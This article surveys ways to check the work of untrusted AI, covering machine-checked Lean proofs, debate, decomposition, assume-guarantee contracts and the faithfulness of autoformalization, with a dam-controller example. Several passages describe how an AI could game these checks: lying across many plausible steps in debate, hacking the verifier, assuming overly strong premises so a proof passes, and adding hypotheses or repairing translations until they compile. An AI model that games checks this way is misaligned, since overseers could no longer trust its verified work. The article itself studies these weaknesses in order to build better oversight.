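# Combining debate, decomposition and formal verification to check the work of untrusted AI

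## What proof, debate and decomposition each check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. A language model writes proofs, programs and plans faster than anyone can read them, and some of that work is now too advanced for the people who have to approve it. The model may also be dishonest. An AI is untrusted if people accept its outputs only after a check that does not rely on its honesty. Research on such checks draws heavily on three methods. A computer can verify a formal proof, two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, or someone can split a large claim into pieces small enough to judge one at a time.

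Proof, debate and decomposition check different things. A formal proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong theorem. Debate can reach the right verdict on a question that nobody knows how to state formally. In decomposition, a judge can assess every piece of a claim correctly even though the pieces together don't establish the claim.

### Checking a proof by machine

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Much of the recent work with AI uses one called Lean. Suppose an author wants to prove that if *n* is an even number, then so is *m* × *n*. The author first writes the claim as a formal statement, using a library definition on which a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some *k*. The author then writes short instructions, called tactics, that assume *n* = *k* + *k*,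 propose *m* × *k* as half of *m* × *n*, and use an algebra routine to confirm that *m* × *n* = *m* × *k* + *m* × *k*. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, a full record of the argument in which every step relies on an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel will reject any bad term the tactic builds.

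This suits an untrusted AI very well because, as Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A language model can therefore keep generating candidate proofs even if some are wrong. Its hallucinations waste time and computing power, but a wrong proof can be accepted only if the checker is defective, as some real checkers have been. The obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs. The verified operating-system core seL4, for example, has 8,700 lines of C code and needed around 165,000 lines of proof. Donaldson, who spent years trying to make such methods scale, says the frontier models of late 2025 brought a step change. He used one of them to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a system he had never used before.

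Donaldson adds that the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, the formal statement of the property that a program, plan or system must satisfy. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the kernel will accept the proof. But the program is useless, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In their guidance on validating proofs, Lean's developers also distinguish between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. Even the strictest procedure in the Lean manual assumes that a person has written the right statement.

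### Arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Debate is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

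Counting prime numbers shows why this can help a weak judge. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has no time to count them, but the rules require Alice to say how many of the 170 lie below 500. If Alice gives the true figure, 95, that leaves 75 for the upper half, which really has 73. A wrong total always leaves a wrong figure for at least one half, so the opponent, Bob, can always find a half to challenge. Here Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. To declare a winner, the judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

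Irving and colleagues generalised the point with an analogy from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (computation whose cost grows only moderately with the size of the question) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks one system's answer and its supporting evidence reaches only NP, which researchers believe to be a smaller class. In their one, modest experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two search programs chose the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other a false one, the true side won on 88.9% of the images. Later experiments used language and human judges. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc,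 2026) summarises several of them as showing that judges do better with a debate than with a single AI adviser when the experimenters give that adviser the wrong side half the time.

Debate depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, and it can fail in several ways. The judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say. A much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute, and even between equals a liar may spread a flaw over so many plausible steps that nobody can find it. Debate also assumes that somebody is arguing for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that oversight matters most when people do not know whether they can trust any AI model. Their alternative needs only one AI system, which the checker can return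 to a saved state before asking each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. It does not need a truthful debater, but it works only for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the outside judgements used as inputs change.

### Splitting the claim

Decomposition means splitting a claim into subclaims that together imply it. Splitting those subclaims in the same way produces an argument tree, which ends in steps that a person or a machine checks directly.

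The best-known AI version is amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Their example is a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. The designs are too complex for a person to judge quickly, and waiting ten years to see how each turns out is too slow for training an AI. So a person asks copies of the AI smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The copies answer, splitting the questions further where necessary (usefulness depends on capacity, waiting times and who lives near the stops), and the person weighs up the answers. The AI then learns to give, by itself, the answer that the person and the copies would reach together. The next round uses copies of this improved AI and can take on harder questions.

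Debate and amplification are closely related. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) groups both with "factored cognition", a 2018 proposal from the research organisation Ought in which a person divides a hard task into manageable subtasks. In practice, amplification has to answer every subquestion the person asks, while a debate follows a single path through the tree of subquestions, the one on which the two sides disagree most.

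Christiano and colleagues say their method works only if a person coordinating several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone. Their experiments did not test this assumption, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a person, on five toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Evidence from people is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if the judges were reliable and every answer were right, the city could still build the wrong system if the transit questions left out the risk of flooding.

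### Specifications and the world

Both 2018 proposals end in a human judgement. In 2024 a group of researchers set out a programme that would end, as far as possible, in a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they build the guarantee from three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain about those effects.
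- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ideally this is a proof, but it may be a bound on the probability of failure.

One of their nearer-term examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires that the old and new programs behave alike and that the new one have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model covers what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do.

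The definition covers safety only "relative to the world model", so a proof that a plan is safe in the model does not account for the ways in which the world differs from it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan of *n* steps that is proven safe in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. One should then believe that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, this is about 37%. The plan may well be safer than that, but the proof does not show this. World models vary greatly in quality, from opaque learned simulators to models that human experts have audited in full.

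There is also a gap between what people write in the specification and what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Harmful" has disputed edge cases, and whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. An easily measured stand-in for harm may work well enough until a capable system starts to optimise against it. They reply to critics that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be false.

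Someone also has to write the formal statements, and AI systems have begun to do this. In autoformalization, an AI system translates natural-language statements or proofs into formal ones. The translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. A proof checker cannot establish this because it checks only the formal version.

### The case for formal oversight

"Scalable formal oversight" is a recent name for using formal methods to audit untrusted AI systems. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term, and von Hippel (2026) set out a research agenda for it in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. Von Hippel, who co-founded an autoformalization company, argues that aligning advanced AI may be impossible, in which case people will need ways to audit the work of useful but possibly hostile systems. Formal checks suit this purpose because they do not depend on which model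 did the work. Where people can state the safety criteria formally, the checks are also as reliable as the formal method itself and require no statistical guesses about the model's behaviour. Proofs used to be too expensive for this to be practical, but von Hippel thinks AI is changing that.

Von Hippel acknowledges several limits. Code that satisfies every stated requirement may still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to state or could state formally. A sufficiently capable AI might hack the verifier. Many tasks have nothing to do with code, and in a shorter letter, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he concedes that the approach will not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It also costs more than having no safety system, so the companies that run models need a reason to pay for it. The biggest problem is specification itself, which he calls exceedingly difficult even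 for experts. In his view the programme is probably untenable without much better specification tools, which nobody has come close to building. One reader answered, and von Hippel agreed, that better tools would only move the problem. A machine can check whether a claim follows from the specification, but nothing inside the formal system can check whether the specification captures the world, and the claim's truth about the world depends on both.

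If that is right, machines should check what they can and people should check the rest, as *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages and few people could audit it, but the theorem is short. Once the proof is in Lean, a person only needs to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem, which still requires understanding the statement, the definitions behind it and the assumptions. The paper grants that this check is not trivial, that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that some true statements have no proof.

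The argument is persuasive for mathematics. Miranda extends it much further, suggesting that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. The Fermat example is misleading for this broader claim. The theorem's statement is short because it concerns whole numbers, which mathematicians defined long ago. A specification of harmful advice would have to include a detailed model of human life, so the specification, which people would still have to check, might be longer and harder than the proof.

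### Four ways to combine them

Each method thus stops at a different point.

| Method | What it needs | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement, a proof and a sound checker | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true, and whether the statement means what people meant |
| Debate | A competent judge, and an honest debater able to match its opponent | Which side's case better survives attack, in the judge's opinion | Whether the judge was wrong, or both sides missed a flaw |
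| Decomposition | A split into pieces that a judge can handle | Whether each piece holds, as far as the judge can tell | Whether the pieces together imply the claim |

The last column suggests which methods to combine. A proof doesn't settle what its statement means, but people can argue about meaning, so one combination is a debate about formal statements, in which one AI defends a translation as faithful while another looks for a case where it differs from the original. Decomposition doesn't settle whether the pieces together imply the whole. Once the pieces are in formal language, a proof assistant can check whether they do, and it can often prove some of the pieces as well, so a second combination is to use machine checks inside a decomposition.

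The truth of the premises is harder to check, because in a safety proof they include an entire world model. A proof kernel cannot test the premises against reality, but an adversary can search for cases where they fail. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a form of this adversarial review for specifications, in which AI systems criticise a draft or produce cases on which two drafts disagree.

Autoformalization links these pairings, since a claim that starts out in ordinary language has to go through it before a machine can check it. *FormalJudge* (2026), a system for overseeing AI agents, is a working example. A language model splits a person's intent into small constraints and writes them in a formal language, and the verification tools Dafny and Z3 then check step by step whether the agent complied. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026)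 reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

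## Dividing a claim into steps to prove and steps to judge

Suppose the operator of a reservoir asks an AI to write the program that controls the dam's gate, which releases water downstream. Every hour, a sensor measures the water level and the program decides how far to open the gate. Before installing the program, the operator wants support for the claim that the water will not overtop the dam in the coming year. Nobody can prove this claim as it stands, because it depends on next year's rain. Reading the code is not enough either, because the program will make 8,760 decisions in the year and each affects the next. But part of the claim is pure mathematics, and a machine can check that part once someone has separated it from the rest.

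### The argument tree

Safety engineers separate steps this way in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build such a case as an argument tree whose lowest steps rest on evidence. They want subclaims to imply their parent claim, not just make it likely. A step that works through a list of hazards, for example, needs an extra subclaim that the list is complete. An engineer who cannot yet close a gap can add a claim that reads "something missing here". This claim has no evidence, so the gap stays visible until someone deals with it.

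The tree for the reservoir has five lowest steps:

1. a proof that the water level stays below the crest of the dam in the model;
2. a proof that the code implements the controller, meaning the control rule that the model describes;
3. a judgement that the model covers the inflows the real river will bring;
4. a judgement that the sensor's error stays within its assumed bound;
5. a judgement that the formal definition of "overtopping" means what the operator means.

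The model can be very simple. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the water level at hour *t*, *q<sub>t</sub>* the volume that flows in during that hour, *r<sub>t</sub>* the volume that the gate releases and *S* the surface area of the reservoir. Then

*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *h<sub>t</sub>* + (*q<sub>t</sub>* − *r<sub>t</sub>*) / *S*.

The controller never sees *h<sub>t</sub>* itself, only the sensor's reading *s<sub>t</sub>*. If *c* is the height of the crest, *e* the largest sensor error and *Q* the range of inflows that the model allows, the theorem in step 1 has this form:

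> If the level starts at today's value, the inflows stay within *Q*, and |*s<sub>t</sub>* − *h<sub>t</sub>*| ≤ *e* in every hour, then *h<sub>t</sub>* < *c* in every hour.

Step 2 extends this result from the control rule to the program. Steps 3 and 4 are the claims that the real reservoir meets the theorem's two conditions, and step 5 translates "*h<sub>t</sub>* < *c*" back into the operator's claim. Together, the steps imply the top claim as long as the gate moves as commanded, the computer runs the code correctly and the model has the reservoir's dimensions right. The example assumes all three, but a real assurance case would need a step for each.

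### Choosing what decides each step

A proof checker, an experiment or a judge can decide a step that isn't divided further. The choice depends on whether the terms have agreed formal definitions, whether the premises are claims about the world, and how much effort a proof would take.

The definitions come first because a checker can't work without them. The condition "*h<sub>t</sub>* < *c*" has an exact meaning, but the operator may use "overtop" more loosely, for example to include waves that the wind throws over the crest while the average level is still below it. A judge therefore has to decide whether the formal definition matches the operator's meaning.

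A claim can also be formal and still be beyond what a checker can verify. "Next year's inflows will stay within *Q*" is exact, but a proof could only derive it from other claims about the weather, which someone would then have to establish. Measurement can help with some claims, such as a limit on the sensor's error over the coming year. The operator could compare the sensor with a hand-read gauge for a month and record the largest error, but a month of summer readings is weak evidence about errors caused by ice in January. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the step from "something measured" to "something useful" as substitution. An experiment therefore usually leaves a judge with the smaller question of whether the measured conditions resemble the ones that matter.

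Bloomfield and Rushby have a good test for such evidence, which is whether one would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. They imagine engineers who vouch for a testing procedure because it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record is, without further information, no evidence that the procedure handles the new ones.

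Whether to prove a step that a machine could check in principle depends partly on how much work the proof takes. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built a tool for vehicles and drones. Its argument trees can mix Lean proofs, simulation tests and stated assumptions. They wrote the proofs for a car's emergency brake by hand, which took significant time. For a drone of similar complexity, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The tool generates the theorem statements itself and Lean checks the proofs, so engineers do not have to trust the agent. If that experience is typical, engineers should now prove many steps that they would once have tested. However, the tool can translate only loop-free code built from arithmetic and a few similar functions into Lean. For anything else, users have to rely on simulation, which gives a lower bound on the probability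 that a component behaves correctly.

For the reservoir, these considerations lead to the following assignment.

| Step | Formal terms? | Claim about the physical world? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Level stays below the crest in the model | Yes | No | Proof checker |
| 2. Code implements the controller | Yes | No | Proof checker, or tests if a proof costs too much |
| 3. Model covers real inflows | Yes, once *Q* is fixed | Yes | Judge, using river records |
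| 4. Sensor error stays within its bound | Yes | Yes | Judge, using measurements |
| 5. "Overtopping" means what the operator means | On one side only | No, about meaning | Judge |

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Proved and judged steps need a common boundary, and computer scientists have a standard way of drawing one. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (*A*, *G*): a component guarantees *G* if its environment satisfies *A*. The environment is everything outside the component, including the other components. The basic rule has two premises and a conclusion:

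> Component *C* guarantees *G* whenever its environment satisfies *A*.
> The environment *E* satisfies *A*.
> Therefore *C* and *E* together guarantee *G*.

In the reservoir, *C* is the controller, *G* is that the level stays below the crest, and *A* is that inflows stay within *Q* and the sensor error within *e*. A proof checker decides the first premise, and judges decide the second. The rule applies whether its premises are proved or judged, so a judged claim can satisfy an assumption in a proof. But the conclusion is then a judged claim too, even though most of the argument for it is proved.

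*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule for communicating programs. The rule is sound, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is also complete, which means that if the combined system has the property, some assumption *A* will make the rule work. The completeness proof takes *A* to be the whole of the other component, which always works but saves no effort. The rule saves effort only if *A* is much simpler than the component it stands for, as "the error is at most *e*" is much simpler than a description of the sensor's electronics.

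A good contract can make proofs easier. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for inductive invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every step of a system preserves. An invariant for one component only has to hold through that component's steps. Their two case studies provide evidence that software can find these local invariants more efficiently than a single invariant for the whole system. Lamport is more doubtful, and subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". That is a fair warning to anyone who splits a proof to save work, but it applies less to the reservoir, where the split is unavoidable because no proof can establish how much rain will fall next year.

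One part's guarantee rarely matches another part's assumption word for word. Suppose the sensor's maker guarantees an error of at most five centimetres in ice-free water, and the controller's proof assumes an error of at most ten. The guaranteed error is within the assumed limit, but somebody still has to establish that the water will be free of ice. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, put each argument that a guarantee satisfies an assumption in its own module of the assurance case. A hydrologist or a sensor engineer can then argue from a part's assumptions to its guarantee without learning contract theory. If the operator replaces the sensor, only the sensor's module and the module connecting its guarantee to the controller's assumption need new work. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian certification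 company, and draw on industrial experience, though the example in their paper is an abstract system of three components.

Vin and colleagues showed the method's benefit with an emergency brake that must keep a car at a minimum distance from the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the program uses the median. They assumed that the radar is accurate when the car in front is wide enough and that the laser is accurate when the air is clear, as the sensors' makers might guarantee. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues proved the contract for the median in Lean. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the situations in their model, so they could run all their simulations on the other 65%. After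 eight hours they could guarantee that the brake works with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system at the same level of confidence. Part of that improvement depends on trusting the makers' guarantees, and they measured it only on a simulated road.

An AI that both writes the proof and chooses its assumptions could make the proof easier by making the assumptions stronger. It could define *Q* so narrowly that even a poor controller keeps the water down, and the checker would accept the proof. The problem would then have to be caught in step 3, where a hurried judge might miss it. The judge should therefore see the exact assumption the proof uses, not only the AI's account of it.

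### Missing and circular assumptions

One can look for gaps by listing each assumption with the step that establishes it. An assumption with no step listed lacks support. If following the entries from one assumption to the next leads back to the first, the argument is circular.

A proof assistant exposes a missing assumption only if the model can represent the failure that the assumption rules out. Suppose the model uses one variable, *r<sub>t</sub>*, for both the release that the program commands and the water that leaves. The gate then cannot jam in the model, and the proof will succeed without mentioning jamming. If the model has separate variables for the command and the release, the proof cannot be completed until its author adds the hypothesis that the two are equal. That hypothesis then appears in the theorem, where anyone can ask which step supports it.

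Circular assumptions are more subtle, because some are harmless. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) explains this with two processes. One repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*, and both values start at 0. The first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Each guarantee relies on the other, yet the conclusion that both values stay at 0 is correct. The same reasoning fails if the guarantees use "eventually equals 1" instead of "is always 0". Each process still meets its guarantee if the other does, but neither value ever changes, so the conclusion that both eventually equal 1 is false.

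The difference is that "always 0", which Abadi and Lamport call a safety property, can fail only at a particular moment. One process would have to violate its guarantee first, while the other still met its own, and the contracts rule that out. "Eventually 1" has no moment of failure, so both processes can wait for each other forever. For circular arguments, Abadi and Lamport therefore use a stricter contract, under which a component's guarantee can become false only after its assumption has.

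The argument about the reservoir could easily contain a harmless circle. Suppose the sensor's electronics sit in a box just below the crest and fail if water reaches them. The sensor is accurate as long as the water has stayed below the box, and the controller keeps the water below the box as long as the readings have been accurate. The water starts below the box, so the first reading is accurate and the controller keeps the water below the box for the next hour, and so on through the year. The same reasoning could not support a claim that a flooded reservoir will eventually return to its normal level.

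### Components without specifications

So far, somebody could write down a contract for every component. Suppose instead that the reservoir's sensor is a camera pointed at a painted gauge, and a neural network reads the level from the picture. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show water at a given height. The usual advice, to specify each component and verify it separately, then fails at the first component.

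*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) proposes working in the opposite direction, starting with the behaviour of the whole system, which is often easier to specify. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object, regardless of how its vision system interprets the pixels. The next step is to derive constraints on the vision system's inputs and outputs that are enough to keep the whole car safe. These constraints serve as a partial specification of the vision system. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the proposal as having software infer both the split into components and the contracts between them. The split can be in space, between camera and controller, or in time. For the reservoir, a split in time might divide the year into seasons. Each season's starting assumption would be that the water is no higher than the highest level possible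 at the end of the previous season.

For the camera, this method starts from the crest and works backwards. When the reservoir is half empty, a reading half a metre too low may do no harm. Near the crest, the same error could keep the gate shut for too long. The derived contract might therefore allow large errors at low water and only small ones at high water, and it would not refer to pixels. Step 4 is then to check whether the camera meets that contract, which is a much narrower question than whether it is accurate in general.

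The proposal is further along for finding faults than for proving their absence. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, paired a program that searches for violations of the system's specification with another that analyses the neural network. They tried it on an emergency brake, looking for cases where the network's mistakes make the whole system fail. Such a search can show that a contract is violated but can't prove that it holds. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath instead replace the network in the proof with a simpler stand-in that describes its errors, either by their probabilities or by the worst case. The proof then covers only the stand-in, so an experiment or a judge still has to check that the real network behaves no worse.

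Seshia and colleagues also propose having software derive the assumptions about the environment, ideally the weakest ones that still guarantee the specification. This would be a useful defence against an AI that assumes too much. The system could also monitor the assumptions while it runs, so that a gauge upstream of the reservoir could alert the operator when inflows leave the range *Q*. They say that deriving assumptions this way has worked only in very simple cases. They add that derived constraints on a component need not be readable by humans. That is fine if another program does the analysis, but a person judging step 4 needs a contract they can understand.

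## Translating informal claims into formal statements

In the reservoir example, a proof checker can check steps 1 and 2 only after someone has written them in a formal language. AI systems now do much of this translation. If they mistranslate a step, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different claim.

### From a sentence to a theorem

Consider a standard theorem of calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points, as the interval from 0 to 1 does when it includes both ends. A translator first searches Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, for the concepts in the sentence, and writes a definition for any that Mathlib lacks. Mathlib already defines compact sets and continuous functions, so the translator can go straight to the statement:

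```lean
theorem attains_max (S : Set ℝ) (hS : IsCompact S) (hne : S.Nonempty)
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f S) :
    ∃ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, f y ≤ f x
```

The formal statement begins with the hypotheses that *S* is compact and nonempty and that *f* is continuous on *S*. The conclusion is that *S* contains a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *S*. Lean then type-checks the statement, checking that every expression is of the right kind for its place. For example, it would reject a statement that compared a number with a set. Finally, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original sentence.

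Type-checking cannot replace that comparison. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives two wrong translations of this sentence that Lean also accepts. They are the first two in the table, and the third is just as easy to write.

| Error | What the statement now means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis: *S* may be empty | Even an empty set contains a point where *f* is largest | False |
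| Swapped quantifiers | For every *y* in *S* there is some *x* in *S* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True but trivial, since *x* can be *y* itself |
| Wrong domain: *x* may be any real number | Somewhere on the line, *f* is at least as large as it is anywhere in *S* | True but too weak, since *x* may lie outside *S* |

A failed proof attempt might expose the first error, because the first statement is false. The other two can be proved, so a finished proof would not reveal their errors.

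The English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so a word-for-word translation is false. A faithful translation must add this condition, which mathematicians take for granted. This makes it hard to give a translating model simple rules. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid the model to add hypotheses, weaken the conclusion or choose definitions that make the claim trivially true. A model that strictly followed the ban on new hypotheses would produce the false version here, although the ban is a sensible default because adding a hypothesis is an easy way to make a hard theorem provable.

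*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper about rounding numbers. The post's author noticed that the agent had added hypotheses to some of the theorems and told it to remove them. The agent tried, then found counterexamples. The paper's definition of one kind of rounding did not cover certain corner cases. The author repaired the definition and found that an extra hypothesis was still necessary, though a weaker one than the agent had added. An added hypothesis can be a way to avoid a hard proof or a correction to the source, and in this case it took someone who knew the subject to tell which.

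Some sources don't state a conclusion. "What are the real roots of *x*² − 4*x*?" is a question, so the translator has to guess the answer before writing a theorem. Lean will accept a proof that *x* = 0 satisfies *x*² − 4*x* = 0, but a complete theorem has to give the whole set of roots, {0, 4}. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on 457 mathematical problems. GPT-4.1 built the answer correctly into 79% of its formal statements when it was given the answer, but only 27% when it had to find the answer itself. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but they still have to find the answer, and a valid proof does not show that they answered the original question correctly.

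### Statements, proofs and whole theories

Translating a proof is a different task from translating a statement. A theorem prover can show that a theorem is true with any argument that works, but checking whether a published argument is sound requires translating that particular argument into formal form.

The third task is to translate a whole theory, with its axioms, definitions, lemmas and theorems. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that most of the work is in this task. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is a single statement, but mathematicians spent 11 years formalizing the definitions and lemmas that its proof needed. In Euclidean geometry, the best method that Min and colleagues found could translate 71.4% of theorem statements once people had written the axioms and definitions. They knew of no method that tried to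 translate the axioms and definitions themselves.

This matters for overseeing AI because few of the claims that need checking are about concepts a library already defines. The reservoir's operator would find real numbers and inequalities in Mathlib, but would have to define the gate, the crest and the inflows. Every later theorem relies on these definitions, so a mistake in one spreads to the theorems that use it. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert review of one agent's formalization, which found that the agent was weakest at choosing definitions, not at filling in proofs.

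### How far compiling overstates success

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a statement that compiles in Lean also has the same meaning as its source. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. Seven were language models with one attempt at each statement: two general models, three specialised translators and two specialised provers. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could ask another model for a draft, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages.

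The textbooks contain no Lean, so the researchers had no official translation to compare with. Instead, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded every compiling statement out of ten. The researchers accepted a translation only if both models gave it at least nine.

Of the agent's translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% met this standard. No other system had more than 27.3% accepted. Three human reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected. A majority of the reviewers found errors in 54 and judged the other 13 faithful. Translation errors therefore account for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap, and overly strict judging accounts for the other 5.7. An expert also checked 70 of the accepted translations and agreed with 67. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful, including the 13 that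 the judges wrongly rejected.

One of the confirmed errors was subtle enough that Gemini and one of the human reviewers both gave the translation ten out of ten. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, and it takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib, by convention, defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses of the Lean statement but does not contain the identity, so the statement is false.

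Lean's error messages helped the agent more than any other tool, but they also produced most of the gap between the statements that compiled and those the judges accepted. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages as its only tool, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number of accepted translations nearly tripled, while the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. When the agent had access to error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from long repair sessions of 19 to 24 steps.

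*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, shows how repairing a translation so that it compiles can change its meaning. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the mistake, so the repair loop corrected it, despite instructions to preserve what the student meant. The higher error rate on incorrect steps is a problem for checking untrusted work, because those steps most need a faithful translation.

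### Asking another model

The low figures in *Beyond Compilation* are out of date for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. About 95% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each. Two newer models then reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only four as translation errors and most of the others as errors by the judge. In nine cases GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently although Lean could prove them equivalent. These results probably overstate the new models' accuracy somewhat, because Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, the textbooks may have been in the training data, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

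A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the compiling translations are wrong, and that the judge accepts a fraction *m* of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction *f* of the faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the flagged ones are wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Someone who sees eleven false alarms for every real error may stop reading the flagged translations carefully.

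Judges also do worse on subtle errors. *Sage* (2026) compared an automated judge with three Lean experts on 45 deliberately difficult translations, many of which compiled but contained flaws such as a wrong index in a sum. The judge agreed with most of the experts on 71.1% of the translations. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that another automated judge, LeanScorer, accepted 42% of statements whose meaning they had changed with a small edit.

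One remedy is to make the judge compare the two versions item by item. In *Fyan* (2026), this caught errors of scope, quantification and intervals that a single overall reading had missed. It also rejected some statements that were wrongly labelled correct in the benchmark. The itemised audit still missed 46 errors. In each case, the judge had recorded the difference but classed it as a permitted change of form.

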